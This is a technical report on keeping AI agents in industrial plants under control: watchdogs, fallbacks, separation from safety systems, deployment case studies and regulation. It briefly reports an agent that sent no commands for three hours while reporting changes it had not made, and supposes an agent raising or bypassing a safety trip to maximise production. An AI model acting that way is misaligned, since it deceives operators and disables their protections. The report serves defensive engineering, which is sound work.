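Plants faced this problem long before language models, because model predictive controllers often ran on a separate computer above the control system. Emerson, which sells a version that runs inside the plant's own controllers, says the separate kind needs watchdog timers and logic for handing control back. A language-model agent will usually run on a separate computer too, so it needs the same timers and logic.

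A watchdog is a timer that a program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the timer runs out and triggers the fallback. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for control functions built into field instruments, describes such a timer for a mode called remote cascade, in which a host computer writes the controller's setpoint. If no fresh value with a good status arrives within a set time, the controller "sheds" to automatic mode and regulates the process with a local setpoint. Because the timer runs in the instrument, it still works when the agent's computer has failed.

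The controller's timer can also fail to detect that the agent has stopped. A small relay program often passes the agent's setpoints to the controller, and if it repeats the last value every few seconds while the language model hangs, the timer never runs out. Engineers therefore need a second timer for the age of the agent's last decision, and the agent has to send an explicit command even to keep the setpoint unchanged. In one run at the Korean test plant, the agent sent no commands for three hours while reporting changes it had not made. Without explicit "keep" commands, a timer cannot distinguish such a run from one in which the agent has decided to wait.

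The length of the second timer belongs in the gate's forecast. The tank's gate allows the agent to hold 70 m³/h for another 15 minutes at levels up to 67.5%, assuming that the back-off starts on time. If the timer runs for 20 minutes, the tank takes in liquid at the high rate for five minutes longer:

$$(70-50)\times\frac{5}{60}\approx 1.7\ \text{points}.$$

The gate may then admit the proposal only up to 65.8%. Rosemount recommends increasing the shed time if a short timer causes a controller to drop out of remote mode. That prevents needless handovers, but on this tank each extra minute uses up a third of a point. An answer that arrives after the timer expires should be discarded, since the agent worked it out for an earlier state of the plant.

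A watchdog cannot detect that an agent's commands are wrong if they arrive on time. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. For the tank, engineers could set the switch to happen when the forecast and measured levels differ by more than one point, or when several commands in a row are refused.

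Missing measurements can be another trigger. Control Global's *Advances in model predictive control* describes a controller that continues with a simulated value when a wireless sensor sends no update. The user sets how long the controller may use simulated values and what happens afterwards.

Operators also need a stop button that works even when the agent's software fails. Atos warns against a kill switch that depends on the same compromised pathway it is supposed to control. A button that only sends the agent a stop message has this weakness. A switch at the controller can block the agent's commands and start the fallback at the same time, even if the agent doesn't respond.

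### Holding, ramping and returning

Once the controller detects the failure, it needs a value to use. Rosemount offers two choices for an output whose incoming signal has gone bad. After a waiting time, the output either holds the value it had when the failure began or moves to a preset value. At 70 m³/h, the preset value suits the tank, but an immediate drop to 50 m³/h may upset the unit upstream.

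A ramp spreads the change over time. If the inflow falls steadily from 70 to 50 m³/h over 45 minutes, the level rises by 7.5 points, as much as with the agent's fastest series of steps. In the manual's units, this ramp rate is 0.0074 m³/h per second. A rate of zero removes the limit, so an engineer who enters zero to prevent any movement makes the controller use the new setpoint immediately. The manual describes these rate limits for automatic mode, so they may not slow down an agent writing in remote mode.

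Engineers must also decide whether control returns to the agent automatically. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* lists settings with "normal return" and "no return". With normal return, the controller drops to a lower mode but keeps remote control as its target, so it can return to remote control when good data resume. With no return, the target mode also changes, and someone must select remote control again.

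For an AI agent, "no return" is usually the better setting. Otherwise, an unreliable connection would pass control back and forth, and the agent might resume a plan that no longer fits current conditions. Before the agent restarts, it needs the current measurements and a record of what people changed while it was off.

### Taking over without a jump

Suppose a conventional level controller takes over the tank and tries to bring it back to 60%. It uses the rule from the start of this report, with a usual inflow of 50 m³/h, $K_p=2$ m³/h per percentage point and $T_i$ of one hour:

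$$u = 50 + 2\,(60-L) + I .$$

The agent was holding 70 m³/h, the level has reached 70%, and $I$ is still zero because the controller was idle. The formula gives $50-20+0=30$ m³/h, so the inflow would suddenly drop by 40 m³/h.

Bumpless transfer avoids such a jump. The course notes *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* explain the cause as a mismatch between the controller's own output and the value actually applied to the process. Their remedy is to feed the applied value to the idle controller as a tracking signal. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes how a controller then works backwards to the integral term that would have produced this value. For the tank,

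$$I = 70-50-2\,(60-70)=40 .$$

The controller now starts at 70 m³/h and reduces the inflow gradually. The level peaks at about 74% after 28 minutes and then falls back towards 60%.

Bumpless transfer also prolongs the effect of the agent's mistake. If the controller takes over at 78%, the level peaks at about 81% by the same calculation, which is above the operating limit. Without bumpless transfer, the inflow would drop to 14 m³/h immediately and the level would begin to fall. Close to a limit, the sudden drop in inflow may be worth the disturbance it causes upstream.

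Engineers also use the term in different ways. In a question published on ISA Interchange, an automation society's blog, Brian Hrankowsky writes that 99% of people at his plants mean a transfer in which the controller also takes the present measurement as its new setpoint. On the tank, the target would become 70%, and the level would peak at about 76% before settling there. The distillation agent drifted in the same way when it adopted a disturbed composition as its goal.

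### Four fallbacks and when each is wrong

The choice of fallback depends on the condition of the plant when the agent stops:

| Fallback | A case where it works | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The level is steady at 60% with an inflow of 50 m³/h | The tank is filling at 70 m³/h |
| Return to a fixed recipe, here an inflow of 50 m³/h | The drain is open and working | A crew has closed the drain for cleaning, and the tank goes from 60% to its trip in 42 minutes |
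| Hand over to the operator | A slow disturbance has a known cause | The acetone plant's reflux pump has stopped, and the plant shuts down within seven minutes |
| Trip | The level is near the rim and still rising | The agent has lost its network connection while the level is steady |

If each stop costs $20,000, as in the acetone simulation, unnecessary trips caused by one lost connection a week cost over $1 million a year and put the equipment through 52 additional start-ups.

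A plant can combine these responses. On the tank, the software could notify the operator while ramping the inflow to the recipe value for the current operating mode, which would be zero during cleaning. The trip would be ready in case both responses fail. Engineers would need to test each combination in simulation, including cases where the agent stops halfway through a change.

The agent also needs a limit on how long it may keep trying before the fallback starts. Vyas and colleagues limit both the time and the number of attempts. On their simulated mixing unit, runs took an average of 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. A 30-second limit would probably have cut off many successful recoveries, while a limit of several minutes would be too long for a fast fault.

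### Processes without a safe state within reach

A safe state is one in which the plant can stay within its limits for as long as necessary without further commands from the agent or the operator. This is stricter than being in the safe set, where the plant may need a series of correct actions to stay within its limits. The tank at 60% is in a safe state if both the inlet and the drain are shut. If only the inlet is shut, the tank cannot overflow, but it will run dry, which may damage a pump below it.

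The tank can reach its safe state in the few seconds its valves take to close, but the furnace described earlier has no safe state it can reach that quickly. If everything is switched off, the crew has about five hours before the metal begins to solidify. Keeping the furnace hot requires power and a working temperature controller, and emptying it takes time, people, and moulds or ladles.

The runaway reactor is harder still, because once it is too hot for the coldest coolant, closing the feed does not help while enough reactant remains in the vessel. The temperature keeps rising after every controller has reached its limit. A nuclear reactor has a similar problem after a shutdown, because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. At Three Mile Island, the fuel needed cooling long after the chain reaction had stopped.

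For such processes, the fallback has to keep operating the plant, with its own power and enough coolant or fuel to last until people can finish the shutdown. The gate should also stop the agent from putting the plant in conditions where the fallback could not keep it operating for that long.

### Separating the agent from the safety system

If the fallback fails too, the safety instrumented system has to act. It can do so reliably only if the agent's failure does not also disable it.

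A sensor shared by the agent and the trip is the most obvious weakness, because a false level reading misleads both. Shared logic creates a similar risk, because a crashed computer or a faulty software update can disable both the agent's controls and the trip. The trip also needs a separate shut-off valve, because if it relies on the same inlet valve as the agent's flow controller, neither can stop the inflow when that valve sticks open.

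If the agent and the safety system share a network, problems with the agent can affect the safety system even when they run on separate equipment. An agent caught in a loop can flood the network with requests and delay other messages. An intruder who takes over the agent may also be able to reach the safety controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend architectures that push data out of the plant's control network without giving an AI system persistent access to it. The safety system can likewise send its status out and accept nothing from the agent.

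An agent with write permission to the safety system could weaken it even if nothing malfunctioned. An agent told to maximise production might find that raising the trip point from 95% to 99% prevents interruptions, or that bypassing the trip during a test solves an immediate problem. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. The agent should therefore not have permission to change the safety system.

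### How a shared failure cancels a second layer

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several protective layers. Its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank would overflow ten times a year without protection, and that a gate and a trip each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000, and the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years.

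Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a common level sensor. With $p=0.01$ as each layer's chance of failure, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$P=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .$$

| Protection | Chance of failure per occasion | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.01 | 10 years |
| Two layers, no shared failures | 0.0001 | 1,000 years |
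| Two layers, 10% shared | 0.00108 | 93 years |
| Two layers, 50% shared | 0.00503 | 20 years |

If the two layers share 10% of their failures, the second makes overflows about nine times rarer instead of a hundred times. If they share 50%, it only halves the frequency of overflows.

Improving the gate barely helps here. If engineers eliminate 90% of the gate's independent failures but leave the shared cause in place, the average time between overflows rises only from 93 to 99 years. Giving the trip its own sensor would increase that time far more.

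Some shared causes do not appear on a wiring diagram. Two sensors can share a calibration error, and an engineer may use the same mistaken drain rate to design both the gate and the trip. A separate review of the calculations reduces this second risk. The plant's owner can rarely measure $\beta$ well, because distinguishing a share of 1% from one of 10% would take many years of failure records.

### The operator who takes over

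An operator also needs to see a notice of the handover. In the alarm scheme that Rosemount describes, the system recognises a priority 1 condition but does not report it to the operator. If engineers assign priority 1 to an agent failure, the fallback can run for hours unnoticed. The notice should show what the plant is doing now and what will happen next. For the tank at 70%, it could show that the agent stopped at 14:02, that the inflow will fall from 70 to 50 m³/h by 14:47, and that the level should peak at 77.5%.

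The operator must still work out why the agent stopped. At Three Mile Island, operators took eight minutes to find the closed feedwater valves. If the tank's drain were completely blocked and the inflow stayed at 70 m³/h, the level would rise by more than nine points in eight minutes. The operator would spend most of that time finding the problem, since closing the inlet takes only a moment.

A capable agent can make handing control back harder by compensating for a fault until it reaches its limits. Suppose a tank's drain clogs slowly over several weeks and nobody notices, because the agent lowers the inflow to keep the level at 60%. The agent's lowest permitted inflow is 40 m³/h, so once the drain removes less than that, the agent can no longer hold the level. It then hands over a tank with a serious fault to an operator who has seen a steady level for weeks. If the agent stops earlier,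 when the drain still removes 42 m³/h, a fallback to the usual inflow of 50 m³/h makes the level rise by 8 percentage points an hour for no visible reason. A trend of the agent's inflow changes would reveal the clog in both cases.

Practice affects how quickly an operator can recognise a problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that a problem can escalate before operators notice it if an AI system directly controls equipment. Both warnings are plausible, but the guidance doesn't measure how fast skills decline or how long operators need to take over, so a plant has to time its own operators.

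A plant could use a simulator to measure how long each operator takes to send the first correct command after the agent is stopped during a disturbance. If nine out of ten operators need less than ten minutes but the tenth needs 25, the fallback should keep the plant within its limits for at least 25 minutes, because the slowest operator may be on duty. Repeating the exercise after the agent has been in charge for six months would show whether operators are getting slower.

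The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. Regular periods of manual operation would keep routine skills in use but would reduce the savings the company bought the agent to achieve. Operators get little practice in diagnosing faults when the plant is running normally, so they also need simulator exercises in which the agent hands over a plant that is already malfunctioning.

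## What working deployments allow agents to do

Companies and laboratories already let AI agents act on running equipment. Some agents move valves directly, while others can only advise an operator. Engineers set different limits depending on what an agent may change.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, an agent controls two valves on a distillation column. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers had failed to both keep the column's liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Operators therefore had to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa.

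The agent is a reinforcement-learning controller that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It sets the valve positions directly, so a wrong output would reach the valve without passing through a conventional controller.

According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers trained the agent on a simulator they built from the plant's design information. They then used past operating data to check how the agent would have behaved when problems occurred, and live data to check whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions. Before the agent got direct control, operators spent six months reviewing its proposed valve positions and manually entering the ones they accepted.

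Rule-based limits now restrict the agent, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Operators can stop the agent and return to conventional operation. That presumably means adjusting the column's valves by hand again, so the fallback works only if operators can still do a job the agent has done for four years.

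The agent's first long run lasted 35 days in early 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The absence of takeovers therefore partly reflects decisions to let the agent continue. The run was also too short to rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate as high as one takeover every 12 days.

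According to Yokogawa (2023), the agent kept the liquid level stable for a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain that level, not the plant's total steam use. Sakura says that the agent has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

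Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the agent stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained usable after plant modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the agent's robustness to plant changes is less certain than the announcement suggests. Neither account describes how the companies tested the new version before it took control.

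### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

Yokogawa (2025) trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the unit's core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers used the simulator to test how the agents behaved near their operating boundaries, and that the plant's interlocks stayed in place.

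Yokogawa's announcement describes direct control but does not specify which valves or setpoints the agents may change, the permitted ranges or the fallback. The fallback matters more with several agents, because one may stop while the others continue. Suppose one agent controls the tank's inflow and another controls its drain, which can remove at most 60 m³/h. If the first agent stops with the inflow at 70 m³/h, the level rises by at least 10 points an hour whatever the second agent does. With four agents, engineers would have to test 15 combinations in which at least one has stopped.

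The first results show 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa published these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not give the baseline period or the amount of gas processed. A unit that treats less gas needs less steam, so the savings are hard to judge without that information.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling in several data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only recommended changes, which operators could accept or reject. That version reduced the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

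*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new version of the cooling system worked. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

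The local check could stop a bad command that the cloud software had missed, unless both relied on the same faulty sensor. The system also discarded actions in which it had low confidence, but this is weaker protection than a fixed limit because the confidence estimate comes from the system itself.

If the AI system violated a safety constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch to conventional on-site rules at any time, and their commands took precedence over the AI system's.

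Gamble and Gao limited the AI system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which gave up some energy savings. Over nine months, energy savings per unit of cooling still rose from 12% to about 30% compared with the historical baseline. They attribute the increase to more training data. Their graph shows savings and training data rising together, which fits this explanation but does not rule out others, such as software improvements.

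Google planned to widen the operating range later. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still presents the project as the industry's most visible use of machine learning, but the 40% saving it quotes matches the figure for the earlier recommendation system. The article therefore does not show whether Google widened the range or whether the savings from direct control lasted.

### Prepared responses in Honeywell's control rooms

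Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June as a platform that helps operators handle abnormal situations. The company had demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to sell it from the third quarter of 2026. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge announced in January that this proof of concept was complete, after trials in 2025.

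Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform limits its agents mainly through prepared responses. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and process experts verify them before operators can use them. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell's Colin Hams stresses that the platform does not generate these instructions while the plant is running, because language models can produce false information. Engineers can therefore test responses in advance, but operators must still handle any fault that has no prepared response.

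The platform can also act by itself, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. The replacement doesn't move any valve directly, but every controller that uses the reading then acts on the calculated value. If the calculated level is too low, the tank can exceed its operating limit, as it did when the sensor read five points low. Engineers could limit how far a calculated value may differ from the measurement and how long controllers may use it.

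Honeywell's descriptions do not make clear how independently the platform acts. The announcement mentions "automated decisions", but Graeme Laycock of Honeywell says in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* that the platform makes changes the user has approved. Operators can also pause it and review its planned actions. The two descriptions may both be correct if plants can choose the mode. The announcement does not state which commands the platform could send at Ruwais, what limits applied or what would take over if it failed.

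The evidence so far is stronger for the platform's warnings than for its control. Honeywell says the platform could raise efficiency at Ruwais but doesn't say by how much. The only figure it gives is from several pilots, in which the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. The other trials Hams describes also concern guidance and detection. Chevron used the software to help operators respond to alarms, TotalEnergies to predict steam disturbances, and ADNOC Gas to find faulty sensors and other anomalies.

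### Measurements on particle accelerators

Osprey is a software framework that lets language-model agents work with the control systems of particle accelerators. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes its use at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron accelerator in California where circulating electrons produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) calls this the first multi-agent system based on language models in a production synchrotron.

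In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to test whether the gaps in magnet arrays called insertion devices affected the size of the electron beam. The agent first found each device's smallest and largest gaps over three days. It then wrote a script to move the devices from the largest gap to the smallest and back, stopping at 30 points in each direction. At each point, the script waited five seconds and then measured the beam five times within about a second. This takes about six minutes per device, plus the time for the movements. The beam size stayed stable, as it should.

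Hellert and colleagues require human approval for every step that controls the machine, and operators can edit or reject the plan before it starts. Approving a script is harder than approving a single setpoint because one script can contain 60 positions for each device, and the operator has to read the code to know what it will do. The range of gaps also came from the past three days of data rather than from a documented limit. Gaps used in that period are probably safe, but an unusual test could have widened the range. The requested scan ends at the largest gap, so restoring a device's earlier position may take another command.

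*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago restricts its Osprey agents more tightly. Most of the deployment is read-only, but agents can be useful without permission to change the beam. In one task, an agent searched two years of records to find which beam-position monitors failed most often, so that technicians could repair them. In another, it triggered a fast measurement and found a magnet power supply that contributed unusually strongly to an unwanted 60 Hz signal.

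Where the facility permits writes, the software checks each one against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. Agents use this permission only for well-defined measurements. For example, an agent can measure the beam's emittance, which describes how much the particles spread in position and direction. The agent selects the configuration and runs an existing routine that changes the magnets, but does not write the routine. Engineers can test such a routine once and reuse it, whereas they would have to review every new script.

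Separate limits for each channel do not prevent dangerous combinations of commands. On the tank, they could allow one agent to set the inflow to 70 m³/h while another closes the drain, which would raise the level by 70 points an hour. The accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to change the same subsystem. Du and colleagues report that the lack of arbitration has not been a practical problem while write access is so restricted, but they expect to need it as more agents work at once.

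The facility's experimental stations use another approach. At one X-ray microscope, the agent chooses where to scan and calls a single tool that moves the motors, controls the shutters and collects the data. Du and colleagues recommend building physical limits into such tools, or into the equipment below them, so that safety does not depend on the agent.

### Agents that leave the action to people

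Many of the industrial agents announced in 2026 mainly monitor the plant and advise its operators. Emerson (2026) introduced five agents for power and water plants in July and plans to launch them in the autumn, with another 28 to follow. One of them identifies why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled and recommends a correction. The agents act only with human approval. Emerson reports that one agent took seconds to find a failed start-up condition that would otherwise have taken hours to diagnose, but the company does not report how often the agents' diagnoses are wrong.

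Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, released in April, warns operators about coming alarms. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have occurred, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). Honeywell later gave the same range for Experion Cognition.

A few minutes' warning can determine whether the tank stays within its operating limit. Suppose the tank is filling at 70 m³/h and its alarm sounds at 75%. If the operator waits for the alarm and then reduces the inflow in the same steps as the agent, the level peaks at 82.5%. If a warning lets the operator start ten minutes earlier, at about 71.7%, the peak is 79.2%, just within the limit. With five minutes' warning, it is 80.8%, which is too high. Even with ten minutes' warning, the operator must react within two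 and a half minutes to stay within the limit. An operator who receives many false warnings may not react that quickly, but the published average does not measure how often the predictions are wrong.

Honeywell's design rules for agents in the life sciences let them advise but leave regulated actions to people, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* (2026).

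Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are now going further by developing agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions" for uses such as energy optimisation and control-system monitoring. The companies say that personnel will keep control of critical decisions. The agents build on a system that the Chilean paper producer CMPC has used for three years, but that record covers monitoring, so it is not evidence that agents can safely initiate changes.

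### Which figures are missing

Companies that built, sold or used the systems reported all the energy savings and warning times in these examples. The accelerator papers also come from developers and facility staff, who describe individual tasks without giving a success rate. None of these accounts mentions an accident caused by an agent, but this is weak evidence of safety because companies are unlikely to disclose one in a press release or customer story.

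The accounts also omit how many actions the safety checks rejected. If the ENEOS agent adjusts its valves as often as the operators did, it has made about 140,000 decisions in four years. Its rule-based limits may have blocked none of them, which would be evidence of a reliable agent, or thousands, which would show that the plant depended on the limits.

The accounts also don't include counts of near misses, which would provide evidence of risk before an accident happens. If conditions stay the same, four years without a serious incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every 16 months, which would be far too high for a chemical plant.

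The time each system spent in fallback is also missing. It would show how often people had to take over, and it affects the overall savings. An agent that cuts steam use by 15% while running saves only 12% overall if it is off a fifth of the time and the plant would otherwise use steam at a constant rate.

The table compares the deployments. "Not stated" means that the accounts above do not give the information.

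| Deployment | What the agent may change | Main limits | Tested on | What takes over | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials | Two valve positions | Rule-based limits, interlocks | Simulator, plant data, six months of operator review | Conventional operation | Vendor and owner |
| Fadhili | Acid gas removal; variables not stated | Existing safety functions; ranges not stated | Simulator, then phased introduction | Not stated | Vendor and owner |
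| Google cooling | Cooling equipment | Two sets of constraints, narrow operating range | Earlier use as an adviser | Neutral state or on-site rules | Developer and owner |
| Experion Cognition | Substitute sensor values, prepared responses | Expert verification, operator review | Pilots and a live demonstration | Not stated | Vendor |
| Osprey, Advanced Light Source | Accelerator settings, through scripts | Human approval, operating boundaries | Live scan | Not stated | Developers |
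| Osprey, Advanced Photon Source | Allowed channels, for measurements | Channel list, limit for each channel | Live measurements | Not stated | Facility staff |
| Ovation agents | Only what an operator approves | Human approval | Early deployments | Operator remains in control | Vendor |
| Experion Operations Assistant | Nothing; it advises | Operator takes the action | Two companies' pilots | Operator remains in control | Vendor |

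## What regulators and standards require

The companies running these deployments mostly chose their agents' limits themselves. Few binding rules cover AI agents in plants, and the most specific advice is voluntary. Engineers therefore have to work from government guidance, European product law and older standards for safety equipment.

### Government guidance on AI in plants

CISA and eight partner agencies published their guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and nobody has to follow it. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and has four principles:

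- Understand AI, including its risks and how developers build it securely.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do the job.
- Set up governance and testing, starting on test equipment and moving to the running plant last.
- Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

The agencies advise owners to limit active AI control of a plant without a human in the loop, but do not rule it out. If an AI system changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. In the tank example, the agent might need approval for any increase in inflow when the level is above 70%.

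For failsafes, the agencies advise that every process using AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also add the AI system's new failure modes to their safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system. However, the agencies set no test for whether the fallback is safe, so an owner could follow this advice with a fallback that holds the tank's inflow at 70 m³/h until the trip.

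The agencies also list bypassing safety processes as a significant risk of AI in plants. An attacker could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around protective measures. The agencies recommend access control, auditing and encryption to guard against this.

The agencies come closest to a prohibition when they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. Their reason is that a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer. They use "safety" to mean functional safety, the kind that protective equipment provides, so the advice clearly covers a model that decides whether to trip the tank. It is less clear whether the advice covers a model that chooses the inflow and leaves the trip to other equipment. In an overview of typical uses, the agencies place predictive models in the plant and language models in business networks, where they might work on exported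 data. The agents at the Korean test plant already go beyond this typical use of language models.

### Later guidance on agents

In May 2026, six of the nine agencies issued broader advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers agents in IT environments and refers plant operators to the December guidance for governance. It is also stricter than that guidance, because the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would exclude an agent that controls the pressure in a reactor.

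Under this advice, people must approve high-impact actions in advance. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and the agent must not change its own permissions. The agencies also want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not define reversibility or explain how to measure it. They recommend a rollback to "known-good agent behaviours", which applies to the agent's software, not the plant.

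In July, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommended automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". These criteria are close to bounded, observable and reversible, but the recommendation applies to cyber incidents on internet-facing services, not to actions on a plant.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

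The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding from 20 January 2027 on manufacturers that sell machinery in the EU or build it for their own use. It defines a machine as having a drive system and at least one moving part, so a pump, a mixer or a robot qualifies but a plain tank does not.

A plant owner who adds an agent to an existing machine may take on a manufacturer's duties. This happens if the original manufacturer did not plan for the change, the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection.

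Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements. Three of them apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year, and authorities may request them only to check that the machine complies.
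- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The limit on task and movement space suits a robot arm, which is dangerous mainly because of where it moves. A mixer can overheat a batch while performing its defined task in its defined place, so its manufacturer also has to rely on the general rule that control systems must prevent hazardous situations. The recording duty covers only safety-related decisions, so it leaves out others that an operator needs logged, such as an agent's routine choice of mixing speed.

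Other parts of Annex III are more relevant to a plant. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A lost network connection must not cause a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

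The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation, which would exclude a language model with fixed weights. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that a trained model counts even if it no longer learns, because its unpredictability comes from its training. That reading does not bind a court, and the plain meaning of the word seems to support the manufacturer's.

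According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. An agent that only adjusts a mixer's speed to save energy performs no safety function, so it would not need this assessment.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list does not include chemical plants or refineries, so the same agent could be high-risk when used on a waterworks tank but not, under this list alone, when used on a solvent tank.

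Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, make the system log events automatically and design it for human oversight. The people who oversee it must be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it.

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A recital in the regulation's explanatory introduction states that an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation do not qualify.

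On this reading, an agent and the gate that checks its commands could both escape the high-risk duties. An agent that saves energy at a waterworks has no safety function, even if a wrong command could make a tank overflow. The gate that blocks the command has one, but a gate made of fixed rules is probably not an AI system under the Act. Owners have reason to be careful with this argument, because a recital only guides interpretation. The Act's original definition also included components whose failure endangers people or property, and if that part still applies, it could cover the agent.

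The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were postponed partly because the technical standards that providers need for compliance were late.

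The Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's first annex. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations therefore no longer apply directly to machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Manufacturers designing machines for January 2027 should therefore expect further requirements. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany had pushed hard to limit the Act's scope in industry.

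### What the functional safety standards ask

Two older standards govern protective equipment such as the tank's trip. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Contracts and regulators can make these standards binding, though neither is law. OSHA, for example, recognises the American version of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice.

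Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which shows how much protection the plant needs. They then write a specification for each safety function. For the tank, it would require the inlet to close at a level of 95%, and state how fast it must close, what happens if the sensor fails and how an operator resets the trip. Each function also receives a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliable it must be. For functions that the plant needs at most once a year, the levels are:

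| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
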